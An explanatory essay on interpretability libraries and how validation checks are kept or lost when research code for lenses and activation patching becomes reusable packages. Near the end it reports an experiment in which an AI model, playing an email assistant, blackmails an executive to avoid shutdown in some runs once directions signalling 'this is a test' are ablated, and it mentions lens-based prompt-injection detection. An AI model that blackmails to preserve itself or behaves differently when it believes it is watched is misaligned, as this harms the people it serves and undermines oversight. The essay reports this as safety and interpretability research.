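# What gets lost when interpretability research code becomes a reusable library

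## What interpretability libraries do and the four kinds of check

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a network, usually a language model, computes between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers do. A paper in the field usually presents a method for reading or changing a model's internal state, along with experiments meant to show that the method can be trusted, and the authors put their code online. If the method catches on, someone turns the code into a library, a package that other researchers can install with one command and run on models they choose. A library has to include the method but can work without the experiments, and libraries differ in whether they include them.

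The experiments matter because a library's readout is a hypothesis about the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as three steps: take the network apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, then test them. A good library can make the first two steps so quick that testing starts to look optional.

### Reading and changing a model from the inside

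A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most current models are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the *residual stream*. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has twelve layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Its residual stream after layer 8 is an example of an *activation*, a vector that a network computes at one point while processing an input.

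To get from the last layer to a prediction, the model normalises the residual stream (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. That gives every token a score, its *logit*, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With h₈ for the residual stream after layer 8, and so on:

h₈ = h₇ + (output of layer 8)

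logits = unembedding matrix × normalise(h₁₂)

The *logit lens* puts h₈, or any other intermediate state, where h₁₂ belongs. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2. Early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, later ones gave better guesses, and the model was often close to its final answer long before the last layer. nostalgebraist pointed out that this result wasn't guaranteed, because a network could perform exactly the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer. The lens would then print rubbish even though all the information was present. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. Their *tuned lens* trains a small correction for each layer. Both are *lenses*, methods that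 translate an intermediate activation into a ranking of vocabulary tokens.

Accessing h₈ requires a *hook*, which is code that runs when the computation reaches a chosen point in the network and can copy or overwrite the activation there. Overwriting an activation to see how the output changes is an *intervention*. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-line example in which a hook sets three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model completes "The truth is the". This flips the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

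The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about where the Colosseum is. The activations have to represent that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation disturbs all of this. *Activation patching* instead replaces the activation with its value from a run on another prompt. If the two prompts differ in only one respect, patching isolates the effect of that difference.

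Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a model finish "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay the procedure out as three runs. In the clean run the researcher feeds in the France prompt and saves the activations. In the altered run the prompt is "The capital of Italy is", and the researcher records the output, presumably "Rome". In the patched run the Italy prompt goes in again, but a hook overwrites one activation with the value from the France run. If "Paris" comes out, that activation carries enough to bring the answer back. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring this with the logit difference D, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

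effect = (D(patched) − D(altered)) / (D(clean) − D(altered))

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour in full.

The researcher can also patch the other way, from Italy into France, to test whether the activation is necessary rather than sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. If either of two components can do a job alone, breaking one may change nothing, and models do contain such backups. The method of altering the prompt matters too. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared swapping the subject for a similar one, as above, with adding random noise to it. The effect peaked two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. So a ready-made patching function either fixes choices that can change the result or leaves them to its users.

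Interventions are the usual evidence for *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network uses to produce its output. A lens alone can't provide this evidence because it reads activations without changing them.

### From a paper's scripts to a package

Researchers used to write new hooks for each experiment. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding the open-source tools frustrating. It now loads more than 9,000 open language models and lets the user save or replace their internal activations. A group centred on Northeastern University built nnsight, whose code repository dates from October 2023 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. nnsight runs the researcher's code inside the original model, either on a local machine or on a shared remote service called NDIF. Parts have different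 names in each model family, so *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) wraps nnsight in a thin layer that standardises these names.

Two other packages each serve one method. Researchers at FAR and EleutherAI, two AI research organisations, built *Tuned Lens* to accompany the 2023 paper. It trains and evaluates tuned lenses. The other package, circuit-tracer, looks for *circuits*, which here means graphs of internal features that together account for one output. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as fellows at Anthropic, which released it in May 2025 with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

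The path from paper to package is easy to follow for "Interpretability in the Wild", a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues on how GPT-2 small works out who receives the milk in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The code, Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, includes a script with the most interesting experiments and two more, completeness.py and minimality.py. These two produce the plots that test whether the proposed circuit leaves out components that matter or includes components that don't. Wang and colleagues call the repository "a one-time code drop" and send anyone who wants to do such research to TransformerLens, which is the later name of the general-purpose Easy Transformer code on which they had built their experiments.

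A paper's script hard-codes its model, prompts and layers. To turn it into a general function, a developer makes each of these an argument that the user supplies. This works well for a hook or a lens, but badly for something like the completeness test, which needs a set of prompts with known answers and a finished explanation to examine. A user with a new model may have neither. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list as a convenience of their library, *circuit-tracer*, that it finds a circuit from a single prompt, whereas earlier work required the user to construct a dataset. This is convenient, and the library includes functions for intervening on what it finds, but a user would still want a dataset to test whether the circuit holds beyond the prompt that produced it.

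### Four checks on one reading

Suppose a researcher runs the France prompt through GPT-2 small, applies the logit lens to the residual stream after layer 8, and sees "Paris" as the top prediction. The researcher could be wrong in several different ways to conclude that the model has retrieved the capital two thirds of the way through its layers and that the remaining layers merely pass it along. Different checks catch these different errors.

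An *execution check* tests whether code runs on the intended module with tensors (arrays of numbers) of the expected shape. nnterp runs several of these whenever it loads a model, including checks that module outputs have the right shape and that interventions affect the output. Dumas fairly describes them as "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees". If the code behind the "Paris" reading passed a shape test, the researcher would know that the lens had received 768 numbers per token, but not whether they came from layer 8, since all twelve layers output the same shape.

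As of November 2026, the nnsight package page has an example of this. It describes a snippet as a logit lens that decodes "a middle layer". Given a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the snippet prints "Paris", but the code selects the last layer, so "Paris" is the model's final answer. An early version of the page had nearly the same code and correctly described it as reading the last layer. Both versions run without crashing and would pass a test of shapes.

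An *equivalence check* tests whether the library's version of a model gives the same numbers as the original. It is needed when a library rewrites the model. TransformerLens did this for years, and by default it also rearranged the weights, for instance by folding layer normalisation into them. Since version 3.0 it has recommended a loading path that keeps the original weights, so that outputs and activations match those of Hugging Face, the platform that distributes most open models. If the comparison covered layer 8 and not only the final output, a pass would mean that the lens had decoded "Paris" from a state that the published GPT-2 computes. It would not show what that state means. nnsight leaves much less to compare because it runs the original model.

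*Method validation* is an experiment showing that a method's readings track what a model uses, on stated models and data. Sensible-looking output isn't enough to validate a method. For example, nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's middle layers decode into reasonable guesses. This showed that the guesses resembled the final prediction, but not whether later layers used what the lens picked up. Belrose and colleagues tested their tuned lens with interventions for this reason. A validation on one model also doesn't automatically apply to another. Given the failures on BLOOM, a "Paris" from a BLOOM model would deserve less trust than one from GPT-2, though the same code might produce both. Even a lens that tracks the model on most prompts can mislead on the prompt about France.

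That requires a *claim test*, an experiment on one particular finding made with a method, usually an intervention with controls. Here the finding is that the "Paris" in h₈ leads the model to answer "Paris". The researcher could save h₈ at the last token of the France prompt and patch it into the same place in the Italy prompt. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", enough information to determine the answer has reached that position by layer 8. This doesn't establish the finding, because the patch carried over everything in h₈ and the lens had translated only part of it.

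A sharper test would remove only the component of h₈ that points along the unembedding matrix's row for "Paris". As a control, the researcher would remove an equally large component in a random direction, which should have a much smaller effect. Because h₈ is one term in the sum that becomes h₁₂, removing its "Paris" component tends to lower the final "Paris" logit directly, whether or not any later layer uses it. The researcher has to work out how much of the drop comes from this direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda are firm that patching does not support claims about a model's behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used, so one successful test on France would not establish that GPT-2 retrieves capitals in general by layer 8.

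A claim test also depends on the more basic checks. It uses hooks, and if a hook fails to write its new value, the output stays the same, just as it would if the activation didn't matter.

### What can happen to a check

When research code becomes a package, each check has one of five outcomes, and a single package may show several of them. A check is *kept* if someone who installs the package can still run it. It is *switched off by default* if its code is still there but runs only when the user asks for it. It is *added* if the package has it and the original research code didn't. It is *never carried over* if it existed in the paper or its repository but never made it into the package, and *removed* if the package once had it but a later version doesn't.

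If Belrose and colleagues validated a lens on certain models in 2023, losing the script doesn't change that result. But users no longer have an easy way to repeat the experiment on models the paper didn't cover, which most of them will be working on.

The current version of a package doesn't show whether a missing check was removed or never carried over. Removing a check takes a decision, perhaps because it was slow or had broken, whereas a check can fail to be carried over without anyone having thought about it. Evidence of removal therefore has to come from an older version that contained the check, or from a commit or release note that records the change. TransformerLens has such a record for a feature rather than a check. According to its documentation, version 2.0 dropped a component called HookedSAETransformer, and the functionality was moving to another library, SAELens.

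The Redwood Research code shows how one could go wrong without the commit history. Its repository is a fork, a separate copy of Easy Transformer with the paper's experiments added. The file completeness.py may only ever have existed in that fork, so someone who couldn't find it in a current copy of TransformerLens might wrongly report that the maintainers had deleted it. Checking this would require the commit history of TransformerLens.

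## The tuned lens: a causal validation and the package that followed

The tuned lens is a good first case because some of the same researchers wrote the paper and built the package, so the work didn't have to be handed to a separate team. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues ran two experiments that alter an activation and compare the effect on the lens with the effect on the model. The package's documented interface has no function for either experiment.

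### One affine map per layer

Decoding h₈ with the logit lens amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. This can be a poor assumption, because those layers may add roughly the same large vector on every input, and the model may have come to depend on it. Directions can also change from layer to layer, a problem nostalgebraist raised. Belrose and colleagues call this *representational drift* and found it in Pythia 12B, one of EleutherAI's family of research models, where the residual stream's statistics grew less alike the further apart two layers were.

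The tuned lens has a learned correction for each problem. At layer 8, a vector b₈ stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers, and a matrix A₈ translates from the directions in use at layer 8 to the ones in use at the end:

tuned lens(h₈) = unembedding matrix × normalise(A₈h₈ + b₈)

The tuned lens gives each layer its own *affine map*, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector. In GPT-2 small, each map has about 590,000 numbers. Giving each layer its own unembedding matrix instead would take more than 38 million numbers per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that these matrices took longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

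Training leaves the model alone and adjusts A₈ and b₈ to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large amount of text:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t

Here p is the model's final probability distribution and q is the lens's distribution at layer 8. The *KL divergence* is zero when the two are identical and grows when the lens gives low probability to tokens that the model makes likely. Each map starts as the logit lens, with A₈ changing nothing and b₈ at zero. Training runs for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in total. Training a full set of maps takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

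The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the word that actually comes next in the text. If it were trained on the actual next word, it could learn to predict words that the model gets wrong, and its readout would show what is predictable from h₈ rather than what the model predicts.

The tuned lens made clearly better predictions than the logit lens. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens gave some tokens too much probability and others too little across the whole dataset, by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the input token. The tuned lens had much less of this bias. It also predicted text better, with lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, including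 models of up to 20 billion parameters.

All of this measures how closely the lens matches the model's output, but a lens can match the output by using information that the model doesn't use. Suppose h₈ contains a direction that tends to accompany the answer "Paris" but has no effect on anything the model does later. The training objective still favors a lens that uses that direction. Researchers already knew this problem from *probes*, small classifiers trained on activations, which can rely on features that the model doesn't use.

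### Removing the same directions from the lens and the model

To look for such features, Belrose and colleagues devised *causal basis extraction*, which finds the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens. They erased a direction by *mean ablation*. If the component of h₈ along that direction is 7 on the current token and averages 5 over the dataset, they set it to 5. Setting it to 0 instead might create a state the network never encounters. It would also make a direction look important if the lens merely relied on the component always being large.

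The *influence* of a direction v on the lens is then the average change in the lens's output when the researcher erases v:

influence(v) = average of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased))

An optimiser searches for the direction with the greatest influence, using 131,072 tokens from the Pile, a text collection. It then searches for the most influential direction at right angles to that one, and continues until it has as many directions as the researcher wants. The influences should come out in descending order, but the optimiser sometimes misses the best direction, so Belrose and colleagues sorted the directions by influence at the end.

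The procedure so far examines only the lens. The next step is to run fresh text through the model up to the chosen layer, erase one of these directions at every token position, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes. Each direction then has two measurements, its influence on the lens and its influence on the model.

At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the two sets of numbers had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that the directions came in the same order for the lens and the model. An appendix has the same comparison at other layers. Belrose and colleagues saw no direction that strongly affected the lens but barely affected the model, as would happen if the lens were reading a feature the model didn't use. However, even directions with almost no effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This effect is small,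 but it makes a feature's absence from the lens's readout weaker evidence than its presence.

Some of the correlation comes from the same direct effect that complicates the "Paris" test. Erasing a direction from h₁₈ would tend to affect the lens and the model in similar ways even if the last six layers did not respond to it. This still counts as the model using the direction, but it makes 0.89 hard to judge without a baseline. Belrose and colleagues report the correlation only for the tuned lens. Reporting it for the logit lens too would have shown how much the training contributed.

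### Whether the two outputs change in the same way

A direction could strongly affect the predictions of both the lens and the model, but in different ways. Erasing it might shift the lens's prediction from "Paris" towards "Rome" and the model's from "Paris" towards "the". Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a further test, *stimulus-response alignment*, on Pythia 160M.

For each layer, the researchers took the ten most influential directions from causal basis extraction. At one token position at a time, they replaced the activation's components along those directions with components from a different, randomly chosen text. This method, called *resampling ablation*, uses values from a real run of the model, so the altered activation should still be fairly normal input for the later layers. They recorded the changes in the lens's distribution (the stimulus) and the model's final distribution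 (the response).

They then measured whether the changes pointed in the same direction. The change in a distribution is the logarithm of the new probabilities minus the logarithm of the old ones, rescaled so that it is again a distribution. The alignment score is the cosine similarity of the two changes, with more weight on tokens to which the unaltered model gave high probability. It is 1 if the changes are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" were the only tokens, and the replacement cut the odds of "Paris" to a quarter in the lens and to a half in the model. The score would still be 1, because cosine similarity ignores size, so a lens that exaggerated every change could score highly.

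Alignment rose towards the later layers, as expected when less computation remains. It was "somewhat higher" at every layer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The source of this modest gain is a little unclear because Belrose and colleagues tested each lens on its own ten directions. The tuned lens may have yielded better directions, translated them better, or both.

The experiments support the claim that, in two small models, the tuned lens depends on features that the model also depends on, on average and on ordinary text. They don't show that the model has already computed whatever the lens outputs. Suppose GPT-2's state after layer 8 represents France, but the model doesn't look up the capital until layer 10. In the training text, "The capital of France is" nearly always leads to "Paris", so training could fit A₈ to turn the France direction directly into a high score for "Paris".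 The lens would then be doing the lookup itself. Erasing the France direction would remove "Paris" from both the lens's readout and the model's answer, so the lens would still do well on both tests. Neither test was designed to measure how many such shortcuts one matrix can learn from general text.

The causal tests also covered only two models, both with fewer than half a billion parameters, although Belrose and colleagues trained lenses for models of up to 20 billion. On Pythia 12B they tested a practical use of the lens, detecting *prompt injections* (text inserted to make a model ignore its instructions) from how the lens's predictions changed from layer to layer. Detection was perfect or nearly so on five of nine standard language tasks, but a simpler detector that used one middle layer and no lens did at least as well on every task except one. Even a better result would have been weak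 evidence of faithfulness, because a detector can exploit any pattern that differs between normal and malicious prompts, whether or not the model uses it.

### What the package contains

The package and the paper came out at almost the same time. FAR and EleutherAI published eight releases between 13 March and 18 July 2023, ending with version 0.2.0, and withdrew three of them. The description of version 0.0.2, from 14 March, calls the paper "forthcoming" and covers how to train and evaluate a lens, but not causal tests. They withdrew that version because it was "broken and cannot be imported", and released a replacement the next day. The simplest execution check, installing and importing the package, would have caught this.

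Tuned Lens' *Index* lists every function and class in the package's documentation. It includes classes for the logit lens, the tuned lens and the unembedding step, functions that load fitted lenses, and a good deal of plotting code. The plotting code can compare a lens's predictions with the model's output in several ways, including by KL divergence and by the rank of a given token. No entry refers to a causal basis, ablation or alignment. In July 2026, the documentation by FAR and EleutherAI still had the same modules, with none for causal analysis.

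The documentation doesn't show whether the developers dropped the causal code. Its index has no entry for that code, but it also has none for the code behind the package's train and evaluate commands, which certainly exists. Belrose and colleagues write that the repository that holds the package contains all the code needed to reproduce their results. So the causal code may come with every installation and merely lack documentation. It may sit in the repository outside the installable package, or someone may have deleted it. FAR and EleutherAI keep no changelog file that would record a deletion. Someone who learns the package from its documentation will not come across either causal test.

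The package did keep the paper's check on predictions. The Tuned Lens tutorial *Training and evaluating lenses* gives a command that evaluates a lens on text it wasn't trained on. The example uses 16.4 million tokens, the same number as in the paper. A user can repeat the comparison between lens and model on a new model with one line, instead of having to rebuild it from the paper. This evaluation would expose a lens that hadn't trained properly, but not one that predicts well by reading a feature the model ignores.

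The developers also set up ordinary software tests. The automatic checks that run before they merge a change include Codecov, a service that tracks how much of the code the tests execute. These tests are useful, but a mix-up between layers would be even harder to notice with a tuned lens than with a plain activation. Belrose and colleagues found that a map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with only slightly worse predictions, so the output would still look reasonable.

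Another tutorial in the Tuned Lens documentation does use ablation, but to study GPT-2 small rather than to supply the missing validation. It examines how the model handles prompts such as "The war lasted from 1721 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 21. The tutorial loads the model through TransformerLens and turns off one of that library's weight changes, which would conflict with the lens. It then uses the lens to compare, layer by layer, the probability of a year three years after the start with that of a year three years before it. Most of the preference for the later year comes from layers 8 to 11, which mostly agrees with earlier published work on this behaviour. Next, the code sets the output of one component in layer 9 to zero and plots what changes. A gentler option replaces the output with one from a prompt where the war starts in a year ending in 01, and the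 tutorial asks the reader why that might be preferable. The last step measures the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

The package's tutorial includes a good lesson in testing claims about a model, but it uses the lens as the measuring instrument throughout. If the lens were wrong about layer 9, the plots before and after the ablation would contain the same error, and nothing in the tutorial would reveal it. To test the lens, the reader would have to compare changes in the lens's predictions with changes in the model's output, as Belrose and colleagues did. The tutorial's code already computes both, so adding the comparison would take fairly little work.

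### A new lens on another model

A user who loads the published lens for Pythia 410M and applies it to ordinary text doesn't need to repeat the experiment, since doing so would mostly confirm that the software works. People who install a statistics library likewise don't need to prove its theorems again.

The reply is weaker for newer models, which need new lenses. *Estimating Prediction Confidence with Tuned Lens*, from Inseq, a library for interpreting text-generation models, gives the usual advice, which is to train a lens if none exists for your model. Someone going by chutommy has done this for four newer models (OLMo-3 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B) and offers eleven lenses for them in *Tuned Lenses*. The page names the training text and includes an evaluation plot for each lens, but it describes no causal test.

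A new lens uses the paper's formula and training objective, but its matrices are new, and the causal experiments tested particular matrices in particular models. There is still a decent case for expecting similar results, because the objective is the same, most current models have the same general structure as Pythia, and the tests came out well on both models that Belrose and colleagues tried. I would be more surprised if a new lens failed completely than if it passed.

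But the paper contains reasons for caution. Belrose and colleagues varied the recipe between model families, keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens for GPT-Neo and leaving it out for GPT-2 and Pythia. They designed the method for models that normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it, and skipped OPT 350M because it normalises afterwards.

They also tried using the lens to edit models. They translated vectors inside a model's layers into tokens, found the vectors with the most toxic tokens, and switched those vectors off. In OPT 125M, switching off twenty vectors cut the share of toxic outputs from 50% to 39%, against 43% when they chose the vectors with the logit lens. Toxicity didn't fall noticeably in any of the four other models they tried. The lens may not be the cause, since those models may spread toxicity over more vectors. Still, anyone who had tested only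 OPT 125M would have wrongly expected the result to carry over to the other models.

The strongest evidence of transfer concerns *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers made from LLaMA. On general web text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of chat conversations, there was no significant difference. This spares people the work of training a lens for each chat model. But the comparison again covers only predictions. Nobody erased directions in Vicuna to see whether the model still depended on the features that the LLaMA lens reads.

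Readable output isn't enough to validate a new lens either. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to turn weight matrices from Pythia 125M into lists of tokens, and scored how closely related the tokens in each list were. For one group of attention weights, the tuned lens raised the average score from 0.0745 to 0.1240. When they shuffled the weights at random and repeated the procedure, the score rose almost as much, from 0.0698 to 0.1164.

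New lenses can also be bad. Lev McKinney, one of the paper's authors, deleted a set of LLaMA lenses from the collection that FAR and EleutherAI share on Hugging Face, with a note calling them incorrectly trained but not explaining what had gone wrong or how anyone noticed. *Exploring Tuned Lenses via Subspace Ablations*, an unfinished personal project, describes an ablation result that appeared with published lenses and vanished with lenses trained on a small sample of text. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the worry that a conclusion may depend on how well the lens was trained.

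According to the Tuned Lens tutorial, people who contribute a lens to the shared collection should state the model, the dataset and the training command, and ideally link to a record of the training run. With this information, someone else can train the lens again and see how well it predicts. Contributors aren't asked for a causal score, though the collection would have been a natural place to request one.

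The amount of computation required is probably part of the explanation. Belrose and colleagues describe causal basis extraction as computationally intensive because it searches for directions one at a time, with one search for every dimension of the residual stream. For Pythia 410M that means 1,024 searches per layer, and larger models have several times as many dimensions. They suggest that future work could search for several directions at once. A user with a new lens could start with far fewer searches, since the alignment test needed only the ten most influential directions at each layer. Erasing ten directions at the one layer that a finding depends on, and comparing the effect with that of erasing ten random directions, would show whether the model's output depends on the directions that influence the new lens.

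## The Jacobian lens: what a 2026 code release included and how others used it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens* and uses it to argue that language models keep a small set of concepts ready for reasoning, which they could put into words if asked. Anthropic announced the work in July 2026, three years after the tuned lens came out, and supported the new lens with far more interventions. The main results come from Claude models, whose weights are private, but Anthropic also released code that fits the lens to open models. Anyone outside Anthropic who uses the code is therefore studying a different model from the ones that produced the main results.

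### How the lens works

Suppose a researcher increases one of the 768 numbers in h₈ by a tiny amount and runs GPT-2 small's last four layers again. All 768 numbers in h₁₂ shift slightly. Dividing the shifts by the size of the nudge shows how sensitive each final number is to that one entry, and doing this for every entry fills a table of 768 by 768 numbers, the *Jacobian*. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, carries the nudge to later positions as well, so each pair of positions has its own table. Gurnee and colleagues average the tables over positions and over 1,000 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long:

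J₈ = average of ∂h₁₂(t′) / ∂h₈(t), over texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h₈) = softmax(unembedding matrix × normalise(J₈h₈))

t is the position of the nudge, and t′ is a position where its effect appears. Software computes the same numbers by running the network backwards once per dimension of the residual stream for each text. If J₈ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. J₈ is the same size as the matrix in a tuned lens, but it is computed from the model's derivatives instead of trained on the model's predictions.

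The Jacobian lens is meant to show what an activation disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" at Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. On prompts like this, the tuned lens tended to show the answer early instead, which its training encourages. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues call "a feature rather than a defect".

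The effect of a nudge depends on the surrounding text, so averaging might not work. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers some support for averaging from tests on open models, where the lens's directions kept their effect across layers, positions and contexts more consistently than random directions did. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) presents evidence that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out.

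### The evidence on Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues first tested the lens as a reading tool. They wrote six sets of prompts and checked how high each lens ranked a known intermediate concept that each prompt requires but that appears in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four, which included rhyming poetry and misspelled words.

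They then intervened. The lens assigns every vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can measure how much "spider" and how much "ant" an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. With V holding the two directions as columns and V⁺ its pseudoinverse (the matrix that recovers the amounts), the swap is:

c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(swapped c − c)

If h contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new h contains 1 unit of "spider" and 6 of "ant", and the rest of h is unchanged. After this swap, the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, the answer matching the swapped-in intermediate concept ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

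Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps would be expected to work at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues also built directions for the intermediates without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a part made of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, its success rate dropped to 6%.

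The paper also compares all three lenses on the same interventions, a comparison missing from the tuned lens's main causal test. On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating either of the other lenses' directions. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also worked more often on all three Claude models. This is strong validation of the method for those models, because it tests whether the model depends on the specific concept the lens names, and not only whether the lens and the model react to the same directions.

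The method also failed fairly often. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked sixteen different kinds of question. The answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was weak in the lens, and number words did badly. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some readouts from later layers make no sense either. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how common these later failures are, which is a significant gap for anyone who plans to trust an unfamiliar readout without checking it.

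In one of the paper's most striking tests of its claims, and one of the easier ones to dispute, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

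Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them was Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, who now leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda found the swaps on multi-step reasoning compelling but was more hesitant about the blackmail result, because the ablation may mainly stop the model from writing words like "fake", and a model that hasn't written them will reason differently afterward. He still expected some real effect, because the model had never attempted blackmail without the ablation, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

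### What Anthropic released

Anthropic describes its repository, *jacobian-lens*, as a reference implementation and says it does not maintain the code or accept contributions. The README documents functions that fit a lens, save it, merge lenses fitted on separate batches of text, and apply a lens to a prompt. It also describes an interactive viewer, which shows the lens's top word at every layer and position, and a notebook that demonstrates the whole process.

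The README lists no function for swapping, ablating or steering. Gurnee and colleagues describe the release as code for training and running the lens, plus the raw prompts from their experiments and evaluations. The interventions therefore seem to be a case of *never carried over*, at least as a documented feature. An undocumented script could exist, as with the tuned lens's causal code. The swap takes only a few lines to write from the formula, but the controls that make the paper's results convincing would take much longer.

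The released prompts are still useful. The documented check in the tuned-lens package covers only predictions, while *jacobian-lens* gives the user sets of questions with known hidden steps, which are the part of a validation that needs the most thought. The user has to write the scoring and intervention code. However, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the prompts for Claude models, and if a small model can't answer a two-step question, a missing intermediate step doesn't show whether the lens works. When Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested the lens on an open model, they had to write new datasets at a suitable difficulty.

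Two remarks in the README could give a new user more confidence than the evidence supports. The first is that about 100 texts are enough for a usable lens. This rests on the paper's tests with Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens beat the other two with as few as 10 texts. The second is that models from the Hugging Face platform "adapt cleanly", which refers only to whether the code runs. The release leaves users to check whether the readouts mean anything on those models.

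### Lenses for open models

People use the code like a library even though it is labelled "not maintained". Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts fitted lenses and an interactive viewer. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a web tool by another developer, loads Neuronpedia's lenses and adds steering and the paper's swap, so people can use at least one intervention without writing it themselves. The playground's script for contributing new lenses prepares the text, fits the lens, writes a catalogue entry and uploads the result. Its description doesn't mention any evaluation before the upload.

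Contributors vary in how they fit their lenses, though several document it well. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* has a table listing the text source, the number of texts (1,000), the layers, and the 16 opening positions that the fit skips. *jspace-lenses* uses a different estimator, which approximates the Jacobian from 32 random projections instead of computing every row. *JLence* rebuilds the method from its description for four Qwen and Gemma models, as its author believed that no public code existed. It includes three checks that require exact agreement. It also compares its results with the effects of actual small nudges, and the two match to within 1–2%.

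At least one project publishes evaluation suites along with its lens. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, describes a lens for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B that took about 11 hours to fit on a laptop. The suites are in the same repository as the fitting script so that others can reproduce the work. The chapter states that the method is Anthropic's but the fit and all the numbers are the project's own.

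Nanda's group went further, working from an advance draft of the paper. They fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 texts and repeated several of the experiments:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping what the model reports thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
| Instructing the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and intervention |
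| Misspelled words | Replicated |
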